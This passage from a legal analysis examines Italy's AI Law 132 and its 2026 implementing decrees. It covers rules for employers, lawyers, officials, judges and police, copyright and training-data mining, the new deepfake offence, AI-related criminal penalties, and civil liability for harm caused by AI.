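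Article 11 applies the employer's duty to inform only "in the cases and ways" laid down in a 1997 decree, which since 2023 has covered only fully automated systems. An employer whose software scored job applicants without human involvement had to disclose it. If a manager looked at the scores before choosing, the employer could argue that the duty did not apply. Fines under these older rules run from €100 to €5,000 a month, depending on the number of workers.

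Decree 179/2026 goes much further. Since 23 October 2026, it has barred AI from deciding whom to hire, sanction or dismiss, according to Zazoom's *L’intelligenza artificiale non può decidere chi assumere sanzionare o licenziare* (2026). Employers must tell staff about systems that affect decisions, which appears to include systems that only assist a manager. NT+ Lavoro's *Lavoro, nullità per le sanzioni basate sull’uso illegittimo dell’AI* adds that an employee can ask how much weight AI had in a decision, and that a sanction based on unlawful use of AI is void.

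Making a sanction void is a stronger remedy than a small monthly fine because it undoes the sanction, and a worker can invoke it in the labour court without waiting for an inspector. The right to ask how much weight AI had in a decision also helps the worker, who would otherwise have to prove what happened inside a program that only the employer can see. However, the employer writes the answer, and a manager who followed a score without thinking has a strong incentive to call it one factor among many.

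FAST Confsal, a transport union, welcomes the principle that an algorithm may support a decision but not make it. The union says companies already use programs that assign shifts, distribute workloads, read telemetry and suggest performance ratings, often in a legal grey zone (Il Giornale del Lazio, *Roma*, 2026). The hard cases are shifts and workloads, which affect workers more often than hiring or dismissal does but are not among the three decisions that Zazoom lists.

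Employers must also assess the risks that AI creates at work and train staff on them, according to Coinlabs' *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (2026). Italy's 2008 workplace safety law already required employers to assess every risk, and failing to do so is a criminal offence. A warehouse that lets software set the pace of picking should therefore have been assessing strain and fatigue before October 2026, though the new wording makes failing to do so harder to excuse.

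The AI Act's exception for worker protection gives these provisions a stronger basis in EU law than the under-14 rule has. La Tecnica della Scuola's *Intelligenza Artificiale a scuola* reports that Decree 179/2026 also covers the training of students and teachers. Article 24 of the law directed the government to provide for training by professional bodies and for professional fees that can reflect the responsibility and risk of using AI.

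Article 12 sets up an observatory in the labour ministry to write a strategy on AI at work, monitor the labour market and identify the sectors most affected. Its members receive no pay or expenses. The ministry had until 8 January 2026 to name them and set the observatory's working rules. On 17 December 2025 it issued a decree on AI at work. Ministero del Lavoro's *Decreto ministeriale 17 dicembre 2025 n. 180* (2025) cites the G7 labour ministers' call for a regulated and proactive approach.

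### A lawyer drafts a brief with a chatbot

Article 13 covers the intellectual professions, such as lawyers, accountants, architects and engineers. They may use AI only for tasks that support their work, and their own intellectual work must prevail. They must also tell the client which AI systems they use, in clear, simple and exhaustive language.

Suppose a lawyer asks a chatbot to draft an appeal in a tenancy dispute. She should first tell her client about the tool, and to protect professional secrecy she can't paste in the client's file without knowing where the data go. The chatbot produces twelve pages in a minute, and she spends three hours checking the authorities, cutting two arguments and rewriting a third. Most of the remaining words may be the chatbot's, but she chose the arguments and takes responsibility for them. She would breach Article 13 if compliance depended on who wrote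 most of the words, but not if it depended on who exercised the judgement. The second reading makes more sense, because clients pay lawyers for judgement, and lawyers have always worked from templates and juniors' drafts.

If she skips the checking, the brief may cite rulings that do not exist. Italian courts met this problem before the law took effect:

- On 14 March 2025 the Florence court dealt with a defence brief that cited non-existent judgments of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court for civil and criminal cases. The lawyer explained that a colleague had found them with ChatGPT. The court disregarded them but refused to award damages for abusive litigation, since they only reinforced an existing argument and the opponent had shown no harm.
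- On 16 September 2025 the Turin labour court penalised a claimant whose AI-assisted petition was full of abstract and largely irrelevant citations. She had to pay €500 to each opponent and €500 to a state fund. The Latina court imposed a similar penalty later that month.
- On 21 October 2025 the administrative court for Lombardy, in Milan, found that a lawyer had cited rulings that had nothing to do with his case. He said he had relied on AI tools. The court held that whoever signs a brief answers for its contents, and sent its judgment to the Milan bar for possible disciplinary action.

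The Turin and Latina courts penalised the parties, who would then have to recover the money from their lawyers. None of these rulings depended on Article 13. The courts in Florence, Turin and Latina ruled before it applied, and the Milan court relied on the older duty of loyalty and honesty in litigation. Article 13 adds the duty to inform the client, which could matter in a later dispute over negligence or fees.

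### Officials who use AI

Public offices may use AI to work faster and improve services, but only to support their decisions. Under Article 14, the official who makes a decision remains solely responsible for it. The office must let people find out how the system works and must be able to trace its use.

Much of this was already case law. In 2019 the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, heard complaints from teachers whom an algorithm had assigned to schools far from home, in ways that nobody could explain. It held that people must be able to understand an algorithm that affects them, that a human must be able to check and correct its result, and that the algorithm must not discriminate.

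A family that loses a housing benefit after an AI check can ask for the file and challenge the decision in the administrative court, which can annul it for inadequate reasons if the office cannot explain the result. The official cannot blame the supplier's software for the mistake. This protects citizens, but it makes the official solely responsible for a system that she did not choose and perhaps cannot inspect, and her office gets no extra money to train her. If she rejects the software's advice and turns out to be wrong, she will also find it harder to defend herself than if she had followed it.

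### Judges and the ministry's approval

Under Article 15, only the judge may decide how to interpret the law, how to assess facts and evidence, and how to rule. The justice ministry regulates the use of AI for organising court services, simplifying judicial work and handling administrative tasks. Until Italy has fully implemented the EU AI Act, the ministry must also authorise any trial or use of AI in the ordinary courts, after consulting the digital agency AgID and the cybersecurity agency ACN. This requirement will probably last at least until the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems start in December 2027. It does not cover the administrative courts.

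Control by a ministry raises a question of judicial independence, because the Italian Constitution makes the justice minister responsible for organising court services but subjects judges only to the law. A program that assigns courtrooms is plainly organisational, but one that selects precedents for a judge to read can influence the outcome of a case. In a resolution of 8 October 2025, the High Council of the Judiciary, the judges' self-governing body, accepted the ministry's role and advised judges against using unauthorised tools for judicial work.

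If a judge lets a chatbot write a ruling, Article 15 doesn't declare the ruling void. The losing party can appeal on the ground that the reasons are missing or defective, but first has to notice that a chatbot wrote them. That is difficult when the reasoning is fluent and plausible and contains no obvious error, such as a citation to a non-existent precedent.

Article 17 gives the ordinary tribunal every civil case about "the functioning of an artificial intelligence system", however little money is at stake. Without it, a customer could take a €300 complaint about a robot vacuum cleaner to a justice of the peace, where people can represent themselves in the smallest cases. In the tribunal she needs a lawyer, whose fees may exceed the price of the vacuum cleaner. The tribunal's judges are better placed to handle technical evidence, but the article makes no exception for simple cases. It also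 doesn't specify when a dispute is about how the AI functions rather than something else, such as the seller delivering the wrong model.

### Faces, cameras and the police

The AI Act bans police from using faces or other biometric features to identify people in public in real time, except to search for certain victims and missing people, prevent a serious and imminent threat, or find suspects in listed serious crimes. A state must pass a law to use these exceptions. Italy had no such law in March 2021, when the Garante gave a negative opinion on SARI Real Time. The interior ministry planned to use this system to compare faces on live cameras with a watch list, and the Garante objected that it would scan everyone in range.

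Decree 160/2026 now provides the legal basis for police to use real-time identification. Studio Cataldi's *IA* explains that they can do so in the cases set by law and with authorisation from the judicial authority. They can use it in particular to locate or identify people against whom there is sufficient evidence of certain serious crimes, and to search for fugitives. In Italy "judicial authority" can mean a prosecutor as well as a judge. This matters because the EU Court of Justice held in 2021, in a case about access to phone records, that a prosecutor who leads an investigation is not independent enough to authorise that access.

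The decree also bans creating biometric databases by mass, indiscriminate collection from the web. The AI Act already bans AI systems that build facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping of the internet or camera footage, so the Italian rule largely repeats EU law.

A more novel rule lets the operator or police at certain places and events with particular security needs link images of people's faces to the identity data on their tickets. Police can use facial recognition on the images only after someone has committed a crime. The system stores the data of everyone who attends and deletes it automatically after seven days. If a spectator throws a flare at a football match, for example, police have a week to identify them this way.

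When interior minister Matteo Piantedosi presented the draft on 10 June 2026, he responded to fears of surveillance by promising that there would be no "mass surveillance" and no generalised "Big Brother". Domani's *«Nessun Grande fratello» Le regole del governo per l’Ia* reports his response but describes officers who abuse biometric data and criminals who break into police databases as the greatest danger.

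Piantedosi is right that the decree does not authorise permanent identification of everyone in the street. His answer is less convincing for the venues, where the collection covers people under no suspicion. It also doesn't address the danger Domani describes. Requiring a judge's authorisation controls official searches but doesn't stop an officer from looking up a neighbour. Automatic deletion helps more, provided nobody has copied the data during the week, because deleted data can't be stolen.

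In NT+ Diritto's *Dalle collaborazioni alla formazione*, Michele Iaselli argues that some less debated articles, on police research partnerships, test spaces and training, determine the quality of all the rest. Officers who don't know how often a system mistakes one face for another can't judge how reliable a match is.

### Can anyone enforce "support"?

Compliance with the rules for doctors, officials and professionals is harder to check than compliance with a seven-day time limit, because Law 132 does not define "support" and gives no measure for the "prevalence" of intellectual work. Formally, a radiologist who studies the software's suggestion and one who clicks "accept" 200 times a day have both made the decision. Critics can fairly object that such rules are hard to follow and that violations are even harder to punish, particularly since Italian law requires conduct punishable by an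 administrative fine to be set out in advance.

The argument for flexible wording is that professional work varies so much. A cap on the share of AI-written text would be easy to evade and soon out of date, and it would apply the same limit to a standard lease and a constitutional appeal. Italian private law has long relied on open standards, such as the diligence a professional owes a client, which courts have defined case by case. Stricter wording would also have conflicted with the European Commission's objection to limits on the professions.

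"Support" is a more definite term than its critics allow, because EU data protection law already restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. In the *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice held that a credit score is such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A court could apply the same test to an official or a manager by asking how often she departed from the software's advice, how long she spent on each case, and whether she had information that the software lacked. The court could answer those questions if the organisation keeps records. Article 14 requires public offices to make their use of AI traceable, but Articles 7 and 13 impose no such duty on doctors or professionals.

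"Prevalence" is weaker because nobody has yet proposed a convincing way to measure it, and the courts that dealt with careless lawyers decided those cases without it. A draft decree on platform workers, such as delivery riders, is worded more firmly. Only a human may suspend an account or end a contract, any such decision made otherwise is void, and the worker can demand a written explanation within 15 days, according to Radiocor's *Lavoro*. But a company could still employ someone just to approve automated decisions, and a court would then have to return to the *SCHUFA* questions.

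## Copyright, deepfakes and liability for harm

Most of Law 132's rules on the use of AI have no penalties of their own, but Articles 25 and 26 amend statutes that do. Article 25 changes the 1941 copyright law. Article 26 creates a deepfake offence and raises the sentences for some crimes committed with AI. Decree 160/2026 then added an offence for unsafe high-risk systems and made it easier to sue over damage that AI causes.

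### Human authors with AI tools

Italy's 1941 copyright law protects creative "works of the intellect". Article 25 adds the word "human" to this phrase and confirms that works made with the help of AI are protected if they result from the author's own intellectual work.

Someone who types "sunset over Naples" into an image generator and keeps the first picture has no copyright in it. An illustrator who sketches the scene, has a model render it and repaints half the result probably has copyright, at least in the parts that reflect her choices. The outcome is less clear for someone who writes sixty prompts and picks one image out of hundreds. Article 25 sets no minimum for the author's contribution, so a court would have to look at whatever prompts, drafts and edits the person kept.

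The Court of Cassation had already taken a similar position in January 2023, in a case about a digital picture of a flower that the broadcaster RAI had used on the set of the Sanremo song festival. The court remarked that using software does not rule out copyright protection, but that a judge may have to examine how far the program replaced the artist's own creative work.

### Copying works to train a model

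Training a model involves copying works, which normally requires the rightholder's permission. Italian law makes two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated copying and analysis of large bodies of text or data. Both come from the EU's 2019 copyright directive and require lawful access to the material.

- Article 70-ter lets research organisations and cultural institutions, such as universities and libraries, mine works for scientific research. Rightholders cannot opt out.
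- Article 70-quater lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including commercial training, unless the rightholder has expressly reserved that use.

If a newspaper reserves its rights, an AI company must leave its articles out of training data or buy a licence, but a university with a subscription may still mine them for research. Article 70-quater does not prescribe a form for the reservation. The directive mentions machine-readable means for online content, and a crawler may well miss a sentence in the terms of use. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to have a policy for finding and respecting these reservations, but opting out does not remove a newspaper's articles from models that are already trained.

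Law 132 adds Article 70-septies, which allows mining "through AI models and systems, including generative ones" if it complies with the two older articles. This counters an argument by some rightholders that the exceptions in the 2019 EU directive, written three years before ChatGPT, never covered generative AI, but the EU Court of Justice has the final say on what the directive covers. In November 2025 a Munich court held that the mining exception did not protect OpenAI where its models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them. Article 70-septies also preserves the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, under which exceptions must not conflict with the normal exploitation of a work. Publishers can cite that clause if AI summaries replace visits to their sites.

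Article 26 makes it a crime to copy or extract text or data from online works or databases "in breach of Articles 70-ter and 70-quater", with or without AI. A university that mines lawfully for research but ignores an opt-out complies with Article 70-ter but not Article 70-quater. Complying with either article is enough to make mining lawful, so the sensible reading is that the crime requires a breach of both. The penalty is a fine of €51 to €2,065, which is trivial for a company that spends millions on training. A civil court can go further and order the company to stop and to pay damages.

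Article 16 of Law 132 gave the government power to regulate the form of the opt-out, and perhaps payment for authors. Decree 179/2026 regulates training data, algorithms and mathematical methods by protecting them as trade secrets, which favours the companies that hold them. Under Italy's Industrial Property Code, information qualifies as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has economic value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it so. A company's selection and cleaning of ten million public web pages might meet that test, even though the pages themselves cannot. This makes it difficult for a novelist to confirm a suspicion that a company trained a model on her books. The AI Act requires makers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, but the summary need not list every title, and the company can object to showing her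 the rest.

### The deepfake offence, element by element

Article 612-quater of the criminal code makes it a crime to cause a person unjust harm by disseminating, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices that have been falsified or altered using AI and can deceive people about their authenticity. The penalty is one to five years in prison.

| Element | Face-swapped sexual video | Obvious parody | Cloned voice in a fraud |
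|---|---|---|---|
| Unjust harm | Yes, to dignity and reputation | Usually no, because satire is lawful | Yes, the victim loses money |
| Dissemination | Yes, once someone shares it | Yes | Doubtful for a private call |
| No consent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Falsified or altered with AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Able to deceive | Yes, if realistic | No | Yes |

A sexual deepfake video is the clearest case of the offence. Rinaldini (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale*, explains that passing a deepfake to one other person can be enough, but the offender must act intentionally and the harm must occur. Someone who makes the video and keeps it on his phone does not commit this offence. On the wording, someone who posts it with the label "AI fake" does not commit it either, because viewers then know that the video isn't real. This is a serious gap, since the victim's humiliation hardly depends on whether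 viewers believe the video. Courts may not fill the gap by extending a criminal provision by analogy. If the person shown is a child, older offences on child sexual abuse material, including virtual images, also apply.

Parody can become deceptive when it is shared out of context. In 2019 the satirical television programme *Striscia la notizia* broadcast a deepfake of the former prime minister Matteo Renzi insulting other politicians, and some viewers who saw it online thought it was real. The satirical context gave the programme a good defence, but someone who reposted the clip on its own as genuine, intending to damage Renzi, would not have one.

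Cloned-voice fraud fits Article 612-quater least well. In February 2025, before the offence existed, fraudsters imitated defence minister Guido Crosetto's voice by phone and persuaded the businessman Massimo Moratti to transfer almost €1 million. The article seems to be written for cases where the person imitated is also the person harmed, but here the fraudsters imitated Crosetto to take money from Moratti. A prosecutor would more naturally charge fraud and add the new aggravating circumstance for the use of AI.

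### When the victim must complain

Prosecutors normally need a complaint from the victim, who has three months from learning of the offence to file one. They can act without it if the deepfake is connected with another crime that needs no complaint, such as extortion, if the target is a public authority attacked because of its functions, or if the victim is incapable "through age or infirmity". The stalking offence in the same part of the code refers simply to "a minor", so a defence lawyer could argue that a capable 16-year-old victim of a deepfake must file her own complaint.

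Article 612-quater covers only acts since 10 October 2025, so prosecutors in Sassari had to charge two men with defamation over pornographic videos, uploaded in 2020, that showed Giorgia Meloni's face. She sought €100,000 in damages. In October 2025 the Garante ordered the company behind Clothoff, an app that generates fake nudes, to stop processing Italian users' data. Later that month a television journalist said she had gone to the police over AI-generated nude pictures of her on an international forum. Article 612-quater has a practical limit in cases like hers, because the police must first identify an anonymous uploader who may live abroad.

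For such victims, getting the content removed may matter more than seeing the offender sentenced. The government's explanatory report on draft no. 418, printed by the Italian Senate, describes an amendment that lets courts seize AI-generated content before anyone is convicted, by ordering online intermediaries to act.

Denmark took a different approach in a bill its government put out for consultation in 2025. The bill would use copyright law to give everyone a right over realistic digital imitations of their face, body and voice until 50 years after death, with exceptions for parody and satire. Victims could demand removal and compensation without proving intent to harm. Italy's older civil rules on portraits already allow some claims of this kind, but they predate voice cloning by decades. Under Italian criminal law, the police can use their powers to trace the uploader, but the legal test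 is stricter.

### Longer sentences for crimes committed with AI

Article 26 also adds a general aggravating circumstance to Article 61 of the criminal code. It can raise a sentence by up to a third, but applies only if the AI was an insidious means of committing the crime, hindered public or private defence, or made the consequences worse. A fraudster who clones a daughter's voice to call her father qualifies, but one who asks a chatbot to correct the spelling in one email probably does not. The circumstance cannot apply to the deepfake offence because AI is already an element of that crime.

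The Gazzetta Ufficiale prints this circumstance as number 11-decies, but scholars cite it as 11-undecies because a security decree of April 2025 had already used 11-decies for certain crimes committed in or near railway stations. The error should not affect the rule's validity, but anyone who looks up the printed number may find the circumstance about railway stations instead.

Two kinds of crime have their own heavier penalties when committed with AI. One is deceiving citizens so that they cannot exercise a political right, or exercise it against their will, which normally carries one to five years in prison but two to six with AI. A fake recording of a mayor announcing that a polling station has moved would be covered. A fake video of a candidate taking a bribe is less clearly covered, because a voter who believes it still votes as she wishes.

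Market manipulation with AI carries two to seven years in prison, with a fine of €25,000 to €6 million where listed securities are involved. The printed text of the basic offence for listed securities gives one to six years, but a 2005 law doubled the penalties in that statute, making the range two to twelve. If the doubling does not also apply to the new range, a provision meant to punish the use of AI more harshly instead lowers the maximum sentence from twelve years to seven.

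### Prison for missing safeguards

Decree 160/2026 added Article 437-bis to the criminal code. It punishes people who endanger life or safety by failing to adopt technical safety or human-oversight measures for a high-risk AI system. According to NT+ Diritto, the sentence is one to five years, or two to eight if the failure endangers state security. Unlawfully altering a high-risk system carries a sentence of two to six years, or three to ten if it endangers state security.

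The offence requires a real danger, even if nobody is hurt. For example, the danger already exists if a company sells an AI safety component that lets lift doors open between floors, and an inspector finds the fault in a lift that residents are using. A missing signature in the technical file creates no such danger and is still dealt with through administrative fines. The government compared the offence to Article 437, which punishes employers who fail to install equipment that prevents workplace accidents.

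Draft no. 418 also punished gross negligence, with the sentence reduced by a sixth to a third. Rinaldini considers this particularly important for companies because it extends the offence beyond intentional conduct to serious failings in organisation, technology and control.

Under a 2001 decree, companies can also be liable for certain crimes their managers or staff commit in the company's interest or to its advantage. The decree's new Article 25-vicies lists the safety offence and the deepfake offence. Studio Cataldi's *Dal rischio algoritmico al reato-presupposto* explains that the advantage can be an earlier launch or money saved on testing. Outsourcing the technical work does not automatically protect the company that commissioned it.

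The draft set fines of 600 to 1,000 "quotas" for the safety offence. A judge sets the value of each quota between €258 and €1,549, so these fines would range from about €155,000 to €1.55 million. Fines for deepfakes were 200 to 700 quotas, or about €52,000 to €1.08 million. Courts could also suspend licences, bar the company from public contracts and subsidies, and ban its advertising, but could not close the business. A company can defend itself by showing that it had an effective system for preventing such crimes.

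### A lost deposit, from harm to judgment

The decree's civil rules matter most for harm that product liability law does not cover. The EU's new directive on defective products, which Italy must implement by 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and covers injury, property damage and lost data, but not purely financial loss.

Suppose a woman applies for a mortgage in spring 2028. The bank's own scoring system treats her year of parental leave as unemployment and rejects her. She cannot complete the purchase, and the seller keeps her €20,000 deposit.

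The published decree lets a woman refused a loan by a bank's AI system sue near her home, obtain technical documents, rely on a presumed causal link and claim directly from an insurer. Draft no. 418 set out how this would work. She can first ask the bank whether it has liability insurance, and the bank has 30 days to answer. In court she must make her claim plausible, for example with her payslips, the rejection letter and evidence that a colleague on the same salary got a loan. The judge can then order the bank to produce the system's logs, its risk-management file and its arrangements for human oversight. If the bank objects that these contain trade secrets, the judge can limit who sees them.

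If the bank refuses, the judge could, under the draft, treat the facts she alleged as admitted after weighing the other evidence. Studio Cataldi describes the published rule more cautiously, saying the judge may take the refusal into account when deciding whether she has proved those facts.

The documents show that the bank never checked whether its training data represented parents on leave. This is a breach of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to use sufficiently representative data. She still has to prove the breach, the bank's fault and her loss, but she no longer has to prove that the breach caused the loss. The bank can rebut this presumption of causation, for example by showing that her other debts would have led any loan officer to refuse her. A certificate that the system complies with the AI Act is not enough on its own. If the bank fails to rebut the presumption,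 the court awards her the €20,000, and she can collect from the insurer up to the policy's limit.

The draft is circular because it applies the presumption to claims in which the harm "derives from" a breach of the AI Act, which is what the presumption is supposed to establish. Courts will probably require the claimant only to allege that connection, since otherwise the presumption would have no effect.

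Disclosure is already useful because it covers damage from any AI system. The presumption will have less effect until the AI Act's main high-risk duties start in December 2027.

### What industry and criminal lawyers object to

Industry's first complaint was that the draft referred to "suitable" safety measures without defining them. Companies would normally look to European technical standards for a definition, but many of those are late. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly for that reason, while Italy backed the same kind of safeguards with prison sentences. NT+ Diritto describes the final offence as covering measures "provided for" high-risk systems. If courts take that to mean the measures in the AI Act, companies will have a clearer list, and little conduct will be punishable before the Act's duties apply.

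Companies also wanted a safe harbour that would protect them from liability if they complied with the AI Act. The government refused because certified companies would then be immune, and victims would bear the losses when a system passed the tests but still caused damage. Compliance still counts as evidence that a company acted carefully. The government's argument is persuasive for civil claims, since a driver with a valid roadworthiness certificate still has to pay for the accidents she causes.

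This argument is less persuasive for criminal negligence. The government argued that requiring gross negligence limits punishment to glaring failures in a field where standards change quickly, and it cited the 2017 rule on doctors' criminal liability as its model. But that rule protects doctors from punishment for certain errors if they follow official guidelines suited to the case, which is the kind of safe harbour that AI companies asked for and did not get. Rinaldini supports the offence's narrow scope but warns that a broad reading of negligence could amount to liability without fault and drive careful companies out of the market. Other criminal lawyers fear a new form of defensive medicine, in which doctors choose or avoid AI to protect themselves rather than their patients.

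The government made one change that helps professional users, such as hospitals. Rinaldini reports that the version approved in August 2026 has a separate rule for those who intentionally omit human oversight. The word "intentionally" suggests that a careless hospital is treated more leniently than a careless manufacturer. The published penalties also appear to put danger to public safety in the lower range, whereas the draft put it in the higher range with state security.

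Neither change resolves the constitutional objection that Parliament set too few limits on the government's power to create crimes in Article 24 of Law 132. Parliament called for offences based on failing to adopt or update safety measures, but it set no maximum sentence and did not mention outsiders who tamper with a system. The government added an offence for such tampering, with a maximum sentence of ten years, arguing that it would be illogical to punish a careless manufacturer but not a saboteur. That reasoning is sensible as policy, but a defendant could still ask the Constitutional Court whether Parliament had authorised the offence.
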